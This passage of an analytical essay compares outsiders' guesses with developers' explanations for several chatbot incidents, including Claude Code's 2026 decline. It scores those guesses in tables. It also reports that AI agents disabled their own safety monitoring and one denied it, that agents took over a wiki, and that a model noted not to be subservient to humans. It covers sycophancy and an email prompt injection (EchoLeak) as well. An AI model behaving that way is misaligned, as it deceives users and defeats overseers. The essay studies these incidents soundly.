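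This was a fair warning, but it did little to rebut the main finding, because most of the fall came in February, while the reasoning was still visible, and the later estimates used the signatures. Cherny's mention of summaries raises a different problem, because if the visible text had been a summary all along, its length was only an indirect measure of how much Claude had reasoned.

He also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it reasons. On 3 March, according to him, Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. He called medium a "sweet spot" for most users and explained how to change the setting.

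The first date fits the logs well, since Vanik's baseline period for reasoning ended on 8 February, the day before the switch. He was therefore probably comparing an older model with a new one that reasoned differently, which could produce a large fall without any rationing.

Cherny's reply did not satisfy Vanik. In the discussion under it, he called the decline "a silently-introduced limitation of the subscription plan" and said that Anthropic had been running Claude at about a tenth of its former depth of reasoning for a month, though his own analysis had put the figure at roughly a quarter. He also said that he had set the effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If he had done so before the decline, neither of Cherny's changes could explain it, but he did not say when he had changed the settings.

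About five hours after his first reply, Cherny answered another user, who had sent five transcripts. That user's sessions ran at high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Cherny found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and that it was correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and recommended turning it off while Anthropic investigated.

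That was a real test, but the results conflicted. One person reported that the change made a "huge amount of difference". The user who had sent the transcripts also tried it, but soon posted more bad sessions.

Meanwhile, the theory about a shortage of computing power spread. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that some of Anthropic's competitors were among those alleging that the company was deliberately degrading Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company denied that the change in effort had anything to do with limited computing power. An analyst quoted in the article had asked Claude, which answered that the talk of "secret nerfing" was overstated. Claude has no special knowledge of Anthropic's decisions, so its answer does not corroborate the denial.

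### The post-mortem of April 2026

On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the decline to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. It fixed this on 10 April.
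- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. It removed this on 20 April.

The second change was supposed to save money when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, so that the model had less text to process again. Because of the bug, it deleted the old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude is renaming a function in five files, and explains in its reasoning that the fifth file needs a different name. By the time it gets to that file, the explanation is gone. It can see what it did in the other files but not why, so it may make the wrong edit or start again.

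The bug also forced the servers to process text they could otherwise have reused. Anthropic thought this was why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It had trouble reproducing the bug, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

The prompt change had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

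Willison concluded on 24 April that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. The post-mortem supports him on the first point, but it explains little of the most detailed complaint. Vanik's logs ended on 1 April, before the prompt change and only six days after the bug appeared. The remaining cause, the lower effort setting, came after most of the fall in reasoning and would not have affected him if he had already set the effort to maximum. Adaptive thinking, which fits the February dates best, does not appear in the post-mortem.

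### Marks for the logs and for the explanations

Laurenzo's complaint contained claims about what had changed and claims about why, and they did not fare equally well.

| Claim in the log analysis | Kind of claim | Mark | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude read less before editing | Detection | Right | Counts from the logs |
| Claude reasoned less | Detection | Right | An indirect measure, and Cherny's statement that two changes could have reduced it |
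| The hiding of reasoning explains the decline | Cause | Wrong | The decline came first; Cherny said that only the display changed |
| Anthropic rationed reasoning by load | Cause | Wrong | Anthropic's denial; the hourly figures do not support the claim |

The last mark depends heavily on Anthropic's own account. Without it, the claim would be undecided, because weak evidence for rationing does not show that no rationing happened.

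The next table compares the causes people proposed with those in the post-mortem. Both Hacker News commenters wrote after Cherny had mentioned the effort setting, so they get credit only for what they added.

| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurenzo and Vanik | Less reasoning, which Anthropic rationed by load | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Cherny, first reply | Adaptive thinking and a lower default effort | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
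| Commenter "koverstreet" | Training that pushed Claude to finish quickly | Wrong | Wrong | No claim |
| Commenter "robwwilliams" | Changes to the software around the model and its hidden prompt | Right | No claim | Partly right |

In his reply, the developer's first statement about the cause, Cherny identified the lower effort setting but did not mention the bug that had been deleting Claude's reasoning for more than a week. Koverstreet was right that there was "more going on" than the effort setting, but looked for the rest of the cause in Claude's training.

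None of this shows whether Anthropic made the changes because it was short of computing power. All three were meant to make Claude respond faster or process less text, which would also save the company money. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. But users had also complained about long waits and about using too many tokens, which gave Anthropic another plausible reason to lower the effort setting.

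Anthropic also wrote in the post-mortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models". The effort setting is technically part of the product, not the model, but Anthropic chose medium effort after its own tests had shown that this made Claude slightly less capable. Users who said that Anthropic had knowingly accepted worse answers were right about that change, whatever the motive.

### Detecting a fault and diagnosing it

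In both Claude episodes, users were right that something had broken but often wrong about why. There is reason to expect the same pattern in other incidents, though it needs testing. A user can detect a fault by comparing the chatbot's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, but diagnosing the fault requires an observation that would differ depending on the cause. The number of files Claude read per edit would fall if Anthropic rationed its reasoning, if a default setting changed, or if a new model adjusted its own reasoning downward, so collecting more sessions would not have helped Vanik identify the cause.

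A controlled comparison would have helped more. One person on Hacker News asked Vanik whether he had run the same prompts through a Claude Code subscription and through the API, a test his analysis did not include. If the API had given much better results with identical settings, that would have been evidence of a limit on subscriptions.

Others offered informal comparisons, some of which are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic said its API was unaffected throughout, but one commenter reported the same decline in GitHub's Copilot, and another reported it in an independent coding tool that had hardly changed since December. These commenters may have been influenced by the complaints they were reading, or they may have noticed a difference between Opus 4.6 and the model before it, which would show up in any tool.

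Users can also see a fault that isn't there. In April 2026, a widely shared result from a test called BridgeBench seemed to show a steep fall in Claude's performance. The two scores came from different sets of tasks, and results were nearly identical on the tasks the two sets shared, according to BeInCrypto. Nolan cited two measurements of Claude's code that are hard to reconcile. The security firm TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in quality. Veracode, another security firm, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, about the same as the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

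Small declines are almost impossible for one person to confirm. Suppose the 25-word limit, which Anthropic removed after four days, reduced a user's success rate from 80% to 77%. The user would need to try about 2,900 tasks with the limit and another 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

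## Outside guesses compared with developers' first statements

Nine incidents between 2023 and 2026 drew both outside guesses and an explanation from the developer. It is fairer to compare the developer's first statement with the most widely seen outside guess, right or wrong, than with the best one. When dozens of people guess, one of them is likely to be right, so using the best guess would overstate outsiders' accuracy.

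### The guesses that spread

For Bing, the most widely read explanation was probably the one in Willison's *Bing* (2023), posted on 15 February. The page had over a million visitors within nine days, according to Willison's *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), though many of them presumably came for the screenshots. Willison had assumed that Microsoft trained Bing with RLHF, as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, until he saw the leaked rules. He then suspected that Microsoft had simply given a next-generation OpenAI model a prompt describing the desired behaviour. He also wondered whether a single rule, that replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", explained Bing's strange behaviour.

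The leaked rules were weak evidence that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, because a company can use both prompt rules and RLHF, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A commenter under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* also wrote that, according to a Microsoft manager, the leak lacked the sample conversations in the real prompt. Parakhin later mentioned a "Prompt v96" that would change Bing's tone of voice, which Willison took as support for his hunch. Parakhin's remark suggests that the prompt affected the tone, but not that it caused the threats. Willison was partly right about which layer of the system was responsible, since he named missing training as well as the prompt. The rest of his guess is undecided.

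When ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024, Gary Marcus ran a poll on X about the cause. Most respondents chose "corrupted weights", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know*. Weights are the numbers that make up a model. If the respondents meant a damaged copy of a sound model, they were right that the fault lay in how the model was being run. They were partly right about the mechanism, since damaged weights could also make absurd words likely, but OpenAI blamed faulty arithmetic. Marcus declined to guess, writing in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, "I won't speculate on the cause; we don't know."

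Within days, other outlets repeated the mistaken theory that one line in the prompt had made GPT-4o flatter people. MacStories, a site about Apple products, referred readers to Willison and Mollick for the prompt change that "may have caused this". On 29 April, Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, printed the old and new wording and wrote that "we know exactly what OpenAI modified" to bring back normal behaviour. He was more careful about the cause and thought several factors had combined. But he inferred from Parakhin's remark about flattery training that OpenAI had told its human raters to reward flattery, although Parakhin had worked at Microsoft.

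The theory that someone had added an instruction to Grok's prompt in May 2025 spread with a screenshot of a Grok reply that purported to quote its instructions word for word. Defector's *Elon Musk's idiot chatbot goes full Boer* reproduced the text, which included an instruction to present "white genocide" as real "even if the query is unrelated." That wording would explain the off-topic replies, but xAI never published the instruction, so nobody can check the quotation. The general theory still counts as fully correct, as Guzdial's version did.

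Willison's finding that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions reached the Associated Press within about a day. The remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced in *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* describe the searches but not his explanation of them, so the finding may have spread further than his guess about the cause.

Press coverage and users' complaints are the only evidence for the other four incidents. They suggest that outsiders blamed hidden rewriting for the Gemini incident, the published line about political incorrectness for Grok's praise of Hitler, and a compressed model for the 2025 Claude incident. For the 2026 Claude Code incident, they point to the log analysis by Laurenzo and Vanik.

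### The nine incidents side by side

Each set of marks covers the layer, the mechanism and the specific change, in that order. R means right, P partly right, W wrong, U undecided and – no claim. Delays run from when the public noticed the incident. For Bing, they start with the *Avatar* conversation of 12 February 2023, because hardly anyone saw the complaint from the previous November.

| Incident | Most shared guess | Delay | Marks | Developer's first statement | Delay | Marks | Later account and its grade |
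|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostility | A prompt in place of RLHF | 3 days | P U U | Long chats and mirrored tone | About 3 days | – P – | Company statements and unnamed press sources |
| Gemini's images | Hidden rewriting of requests | 2 days | R R – | Too little nuance for history | Under 1 day | – P – | Company assertion and unnamed press sources |
| ChatGPT's nonsense | Corrupted weights | About 1 day | R P W | Arithmetic errors on some GPUs | About 25 hours | Not marked | The same statement |
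| GPT-4o's flattery | The line about the user's vibe | 2–3 days | W W W | A faulty system message | 2–3 days | W – W | Post-mortem, tentative about the cause |
| Grok on South Africa | An instruction added to the prompt | About 1 day | R R R | An unauthorised prompt change | Just over 1 day | Not marked | The same statement, a bare assertion |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | The published line | Same day | R – W | A bot too compliant with users | 1 day | – P – | Post-mortem |
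| Grok 4's searches for Musk | A model that looked to its owner for its views | About 1 day | R R – | A model that took opinions from its developers | 2–3 days | R P – | Company assertion |
| Claude, 2025 | A compressed model | Unclear | R W W | Two unrelated bugs | 11 days after complaints jumped | P – P | Detailed post-mortem |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Reasoning rationed by load | About a month | R P W | Adaptive thinking and lower effort | 4 days after the guess | R P P | Detailed post-mortem |

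xAI first addressed Grok 4's searches in a note it had added to the prompt by 13 July. It promised to fix the underlying model, which implied that the cause was there. xAI described the habit in the note but did not explain the reasoning behind it.

### Who was right, early and specific

Two of the developers' statements have no marks because no fuller account exists to check them against. In the other seven incidents, each side could have made 21 claims. Outsiders made 18, of which seven were right, seven wrong, two partly right and two undecided. Developers made 12, of which two were right, two wrong and eight partly right.

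In the next table, a right claim scores one point and a partly right claim scores half a point. "2.5 of 5" means two and a half points from five claims.

| Claims counted, in seven incidents | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shared guesses | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Most shared guesses, without undecided claims | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Most shared guesses, without undecided claims or guesses that followed the developer's first statement | 4.5 of 5 | 1.5 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
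| Developers' first statements | 2.5 of 4 | 2.5 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

Outsiders identified the layer more often, mainly because three developers did not name one. When developers named a layer, they were right or partly right three times out of four. Both groups scored the same on the mechanism. Developers did better on the specific change, though no first statement was completely right about it.

The result barely changes without the undecided claims. Dropping the guesses about Gemini and GPT-4o, which came after the developers' first statements, removes the only case where outsiders named the wrong layer. Developers scored 2.5 of 3 on the layer in the remaining five incidents, so the difference in accuracy nearly disappears.

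If a stricter rule kept only guesses made within about a day, four would remain, provided the two incidents with unmarked statements are included again. All four were right about the layer, and they scored 2.5 of 3 on the mechanism and 1 of 3 on the specific change. However, three of the four were about Grok, and outsiders knew that xAI had changed Grok's prompt before.

The two unmarked statements were among the most specific that any developer made. If both were entirely correct, developers would score 4.5 of 6 on the layer, 4.5 of 7 on the mechanism and 3 of 5 on the specific change over all nine incidents. The most widely shared guesses, excluding undecided claims, would score 7.5 of 9 on the layer, 4 of 7 on the mechanism and 1 of 6 on the specific change. The developers' advantage on the specific change would be large, but it would depend on trusting OpenAI's and xAI's own accounts.

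The outsiders' results also depend on weak sources. If the unnamed employees Solana cited were wrong about Gemini, the scores for the most widely shared guesses would drop to 4.5 of 6 on the layer and 1.5 of 4 on the mechanism.

The popular guess came before the developer's first statement in four of the seven incidents where both were marked. The developer came first in two, and in the remaining incident Willison and Microsoft wrote about Bing at roughly the same time. Of the two early developer statements, Google's described the fault in Gemini's historical pictures fairly accurately, if vaguely, whereas McLaughlin's blamed the wrong part of ChatGPT.

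### Wrong, incomplete and uninformative statements

McLaughlin's remark was the only first statement that was plainly wrong, but several others left out a cause. Anthropic described only two of three bugs in September 2025, and in April 2026 Cherny didn't mention the bug that was deleting Claude's reasoning. Musk left out the instructions that xAI later blamed, and his was the only omission that shifted blame from the company to its users.

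Google's first statement about Gemini was true but explained little about the cause. Anyone who had seen the pictures already knew that Gemini was adding variety where it was historically inaccurate. Microsoft's remark about the chatbot mirroring users' tone didn't explain much more, but its point about long chats was useful because users could start a new conversation.

Developers sometimes admitted a fault without giving a cause, as xAI did on 8 July 2025 when it promised to block hate speech. These messages do not count as first statements. Counting them would make developers look faster and even less informative.

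### The best guesses, the popular ones and Willison's

In six of the nine incidents, someone outside the company had a better explanation than the most shared one. The best guesses in the table below came from Branwen on Bing, Ars Technica on Gemini, Goedecke on GPT-4o, Guzdial on Grok and South Africa, Mahadevan on the Hitler replies, and Willison on the searches for Musk's views. In the other three incidents, no guess scored higher than the most shared one. The scores leave out undecided claims.

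| Guesses | Incidents | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each incident | 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1.5 of 7 |
| Most shared in each incident | 9 | 7.5 of 9 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Willison | 4 | 2.5 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Mowshowitz | 1 | 0.5 of 1 | 0.5 of 1 | No claim |

The most accurate outsider was a different person in almost every incident, so nobody could have known at the time whom to follow. In April 2025, for example, a reader had no obvious reason to trust Goedecke, who had no inside knowledge, over Willison, who had the leaked prompts and an OpenAI employee's word.

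A practical option for readers is to follow one analyst, such as Willison. His record is mixed, but four incidents are too few to judge his skill. He also wrote three of the nine most shared guesses, so his row partly repeats the one above it. In his two clearest misses, on GPT-4o and the Hitler replies, he picked out a suspicious line in a prompt as the cause.

Willison made other guesses that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. On 12 July 2025, he passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, had measures to stop it from revealing its prompt. He then added that a display bug might be the cause, because the prompt seemed to contain formatting tags that the interface could not show. In a second update, he suggested that the model might have found another version's prompt by searching, and he concluded that it was impossible to tell. He also suspected that nobody on the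 relevant Microsoft teams had seen the November 2022 complaint because it was too incomprehensible to pass on.

Willison marks his corrections on the original posts, so his mistakes are unusually easy to count. Someone who quietly deletes a wrong guess will appear to have a better record.

Mowshowitz wrote a lot about these incidents, but only his explanation of the Hitler replies is both dated and early enough to score. His remark about engagement, which Semafor carried, is undated. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he predicted that memory would make flattery more effective because it would give the model information about what each user wanted to hear. OpenAI had already said that memory could make flattery worse, so the prediction does not count as an early guess.

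### Blaming the latest change

A very simple forecaster would always blame the latest publicly known change. This requires no knowledge of how language models work, so an analyst who understands them should do better.

For GPT-4o, the rule points to the model update of 25 April. That is the right layer and partly the right change, since the update included the new reward signal. This guess is more accurate than McLaughlin's or Willison's. For the Hitler replies, the rule points to the prompt lines that xAI had published two days earlier, which is the same mistake most outsiders made. For Grok 4, it points to the new model, which is the right layer, but xAI never named a specific change.

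The latest known changes to Bing and Gemini were the launches of Bing's chatbot and Gemini's generated pictures of people. Both products seem to have had their faults at launch, so the rule is partly right about the change. But each launch introduced several layers at once, and the rule can't be used to tell which layer was at fault.

The rule is bound to miss the specific change when the company has not announced it, as with ChatGPT's nonsense, Grok's replies about South Africa and Claude's three bugs in 2025. For Claude Code in 2026, there are two candidate changes, both in the serving software. The rule is wrong if it leads users to the hiding of Claude's reasoning, the cause given in the log analysis, and partly right if they already knew about the lower effort setting.

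The rule gets the layer right in the four incidents where it can name one, and scores 1.5 or 2 of 8 on the specific change. The best outsiders scored 1.5 of 7 on the specific change, so their expertise seems to have given them little or no advantage there. They did much better on the mechanism, which the rule doesn't address. The rule also gets its half-points easily, because a guess like "They launched a new product" is rarely wrong when the incident involves a new product. Such a guess doesn't identify what to fix.

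The rule cannot identify a change that a developer has not announced, but Guzdial inferred one at xAI from how quickly and widely Grok's behaviour had shifted.

### Why developers speak late or vaguely

Developers have the logs, the training records and the list of recent changes. Outside researchers had less to work with in 2023, when they reported that GPT-4's performance had changed. OpenAI had not published test results for every update, and its spokesperson declined to comment on the research. The researchers could rely only on their own tests and general knowledge, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

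That makes a developer's silence harmful, but a company that waits may not know the cause yet, even though it has the records. Lambert estimated that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and thought that AI companies still work with very incomplete information. Even with full access to its own code, Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

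A developer may also be unable to publish everything it knows. Naming an employee during an investigation could expose the company to a lawsuit, and details of how it weighs training rewards would help competitors. These limits can excuse only some omissions. xAI could have published the instruction behind Grok's replies about South Africa without identifying anyone, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose how the model had been changed.

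The best argument for waiting is that people give a developer's guess more weight than an outsider's. Willison looked for a fault in the prompt because of McLaughlin's remark, and other writers repeated what he found. If McLaughlin had waited until Friday, when OpenAI published its long account, some of them might still have blamed the prompt, but without an employee's support.

But vague statements also let mistakes go uncorrected. OpenAI's short post of 29 April did not mention that the company had already edited the prompt, and Willison (2025), seeing no denial, kept his theory about the fix. One sentence saying that the prompt edit was temporary would have warned him, and OpenAI could have written it without knowing the full cause.

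Companies also differ in how willing they are to comment. DiResta contrasted Google's public apology for Gemini with Musk's behaviour when his own chatbot, Grok, went wrong in May 2025. By Musk's account, a senior Google executive had spent an hour on the phone with him in February 2024, promising to fix Gemini. During the Grok incident, Musk posted about South African politics and a character in the video game Diablo, but did not directly acknowledge Grok's replies.

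Developers can make early statements without guessing at the cause. In February 2024, OpenAI announced within minutes that it had identified the problem with ChatGPT, and it explained the cause a day later. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had found the causes of Claude's faults and would publish a technical post-mortem the following week, which it did five days later. Users had to wait for both explanations, but neither company gave a wrong one in the meantime.

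Even a long account from a developer can leave the cause unclear. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI had explained its decision to release the flattering model well enough for outsiders to judge it, but had said less about how the flattery arose. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also quotes John Pressman, who writes about AI, as saying there was too little detail to tell a "deployment booboo" from "a five alarm fire".

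## Why some guesses succeed and how the record misleads

Guzdial and Kellogg both knew how language models work, but only Guzdial correctly explained Grok's replies about South Africa. Guzdial asked what kind of change would most easily produce a sudden fault in unrelated answers, while Kellogg relied on the incident's resemblance to a famous demonstration.

### What outsiders can work with

A sudden start helps outsiders guess the cause of an incident because few changes take effect within hours. A visible record of what the system did often helps more. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had been writing there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment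 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The edit history showed what the agents had written but not why they had written it.

To find the cause of an incident, an outsider usually needs a test that other people can repeat or an earlier version to compare with. Willison ran such a test on Grok 4 by rewording his question. When he blamed a line in ChatGPT's prompt, he had no earlier version to compare with.

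An outsider who knows how companies build chatbots can list possible causes of an incident, but still needs evidence to tell which one was responsible. Ars Technica recognised Gemini's rewriting because OpenAI had done something similar, and Goedecke understood what training on approval does. But the same kind of knowledge led Messing to blame training for Grok's praise of Hitler.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on methods from fields such as aviation to list the information investigators need. They sort causes into system factors (such as training and the system prompt), contextual factors (such as the task and the tools) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking part of the input). Their list is for agents, but most of it applies to chatbots. The right-hand column below shows how much of this information outsiders had in the nine incidents.

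| Information investigators need | Did outsiders have it? |
|---|---|
| Model's responses | Yes, but mostly ones that users had picked |
| Users' prompts | Often, in screenshots that could leave out earlier messages |
| System prompts | Sometimes, through leaks or xAI's publication, and not always complete |
| Posts, web pages and other material the model read | Partly, for Bing and Grok |
| Model's reasoning | Partly, for Grok 4 and Claude Code |
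| Logs from the software around the model | No, except for users' own Claude Code sessions |
| Records of changes to the system | Rarely; the history of Grok's published prompts was one exception |
| Exact version and settings | Mostly no |
| Access to the model for re-running the incident | Only through the public product or API |

Outsiders hardly ever had the record of changes, which is the evidence most likely to reveal the specific change. That helps explain why even the best of them seldom identified that change correctly.

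Even an investigator with everything on the list might not find the cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI, and that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. When they wrote, Anthropic also kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so someone who started investigating two months later might find nothing.

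EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information was enough to show that Copilot's software had failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. As with Bing, outsiders could tell which part of the system had failed but not how.

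### Starting odds for outages and for odd behaviour

It helps to know how often each kind of cause occurs before weighing any evidence. The best figures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Microsoft's services include Azure OpenAI, through which companies use GPT models. The researchers drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents. To study causes, they used a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations and left out false alarms. Microsoft did not let them publish the exact number of incidents.

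| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out GPUs |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Too few copies of a model running during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | A faulty upload check that accepts a malformed dataset |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | Badly formed queries that overload it |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Expired credentials |

No cause dominates, so someone who always blamed infrastructure would be wrong in almost three cases out of four. A vaguer guess, such as "something in the serving layer", would do much better, because the four categories other than customers' use account for 85.9% of cases and most of those faults would belong to that layer.

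These odds apply to outages and much less to odd behaviour. Slow or failing services made up 49.8% of the incidents and failed deployments another 35.7%. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, and some of those were faults in content filters. None of the five causes is a flaw in the model's training. When GPT-4o flattered a user, the request succeeded and the servers were healthy, so there was nothing to trigger an alarm. People also agree on when a service is down, but they can disagree about whether a chatbot has become too flattering or always was.

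The nine incidents are a small sample, but they suggest different starting odds for the cause of strange behaviour, about 1 : 1 : 1. The main fault was in the model or its training three times (Bing, GPT-4o and Grok 4's searches), in the instructions three times (Gemini and the other two Grok incidents) and in the serving software three times (ChatGPT's nonsense and both of Claude's declines).

Suppose a chatbot starts behaving oddly within an hour and nobody has announced a new model. If training faults appear this way one time in ten, and faults in the instructions and in the serving software each do so one time in two, the odds become 1 : 5 : 5. The probability of a training fault falls from 33% to 9%, and the other two causes remain equally likely. An outsider has to look at the replies to tell those two apart. Replies that keep returning to one political topic suggest a fault in the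 instructions, while gibberish suggests one in the serving software.

Chen and colleagues also found good reason not to infer a cause from the repair. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers fixed only 7.6% by changing code. They often chose a faster fix, such as reverting to an earlier version, and 19.7% of the incidents ended without any repair. Microsoft's engineers had trouble locating faults too. Incidents reported by people rather than automatic monitors moved from one team to another 14.3% of the time, though some needed more than one team anyway.

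### How luck can look like skill

Suppose 20 people each independently pick one of the five layers at random, with all the layers equally likely. Each person has an 80% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

Over nine such incidents, the chance of at least one correct guess for each is about 90%. The best outside guess was right about the layer in all nine real incidents, so that result alone is hardly evidence of skill. With only five random guessers per incident, the chance would be about 3%, so it matters a great deal how many people guessed, and nobody has counted them. People also copy each other, so a hundred posts that blame the system prompt because of the same screenshot amount to little more than one guess.

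Luck is a weaker explanation for getting the mechanism right, because there are many more possibilities. If there were 50 equally likely mechanisms, 20 random guesses would include the right one only about a third of the time.

One person's run of correct guesses can also mislead. Someone who picks layers at random has a 0.8% chance of being right three times in a row. Among 200 such people, there is an 80% chance that at least one will do so and look like an expert. The run is informative only if readers chose whom to follow before it began.

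Even without this kind of selection, a short record is weak evidence of an analyst's accuracy. Suppose an analyst is right about 6 of 8 incidents, or 75%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the analyst's true success rate runs from about 35% to 97%, so the analyst could be a poor guesser or an excellent one. An analyst with a true rate of 35% would still get 6 or more right about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 97% would get 6 or fewer right about as often.

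Narrowing the range to about ten percentage points either side of 75% would take roughly 72 incidents. The nine incidents span a little more than three years, so collecting 72 at that rate would take about 25 years. Three of the nine involved Grok, and someone who had learned how xAI works would have had an advantage in all three.

### What goes missing from the record

Correct guesses are easier to find afterwards because the people who made them link to them and others quote them. If someone posts ten guesses, gets four right and later deletes three of the wrong ones, their accuracy appears to be 57% (4 of 7) instead of 40%. The researchers who studied the German wiki could recover deleted pages, but most social networks have no public edit history of that kind. Editing a post also inflates the record if the author adds the right answer without dating the change.

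Vague guesses distort the record in the same direction. "They changed something" and "the guardrails failed" would fit most of the nine incidents, and a reader who already knows the answer may read more into such phrases than the guesser meant. One check is to ask which explanations a guess would have ruled out, and to give it no credit if there are none.

Guesses about an incident can't be scored if nobody ever explains it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine tasks and that one of them had denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, wrote that the reason was still unknown. If incidents like this are harder to explain than the others, leaving them out makes outsiders look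 more accurate than they are. Suppose an analyst is right about 6 of 8 explained incidents (75%) and has also guessed about 4 unexplained ones. The analyst's score over all 12 could be between 50% and 83%.

In most of the nine incidents, only the company confirmed the cause. Suppose an outsider is right three times in four, the company's accounts are right four times in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in only 60% of incidents, so checking the outsider's guesses against the company's accounts will understate the outsider's accuracy, unless both often make the same mistake. But if a company adopts a popular explanation, as xAI could have done with Willison's, the same check will overstate outsiders' accuracy. Nobody can tell which has happened just from whether a guess matches the company's account.

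The way people collect incidents can also change the result. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public reports of failures and security flaws involving AI agents. Somebody suffered actual harm in 24% of the 336 cases where a generative AI system itself took the action. The figure rose to 40% when the researchers removed the ten websites that supplied the most cases, because those sites mostly published demonstrations. The researchers warn that their registry is not a census. A collection of guesses can depend just as heavily on a few prolific writers, such as Willison.

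### Labels for causes

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, already has a way to record uncertain causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it because outsiders seldom know the exact cause. An annotator labels an incident with one or more technical causes, marks each label as "known" or "potential", and attaches the passage that supports it. The annotator can also explain the reasoning. In the database's *GMF*, "known" means that a failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and "potential" that it probably did. Reviewers can later raise or lower the confidence.

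The labels cover only part of the database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 188 incidents with labels from this system among more than 750. By March 2026, the database had grown to 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The labels are too broad for scoring early guesses. "Generalization failure", the most common known cause, applies to 68 incidents but does not specify a layer or a change. The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor used had an average of 3.8 technical causes each, so a loose guess had several chances to match one. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, an incident labeled "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might have found out whether the company had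 given its human raters bad instructions.

The labels also come largely from outsiders' reading of news reports, so grading outsiders' guesses against them would compare one set of inferences with another. The format is still useful because it gives the evidence and a stated confidence for each claim about a cause.

### Newer reporting schemes

Kumar and colleagues use a stricter version of this format. Each record needs a source and an exact quotation, and a field stays blank if the source does not support an entry. All 487 records were checked by a second person, who could see the original labels. But the registry is meant for agents, so a chatbot that merely flattered its users would probably not be included.

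OpenAI introduced its own disclosure framework in September 2026, after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described six cases under the framework. In one, a model in training left notes 27 times telling itself not to be subservient to humans. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI can still withhold cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

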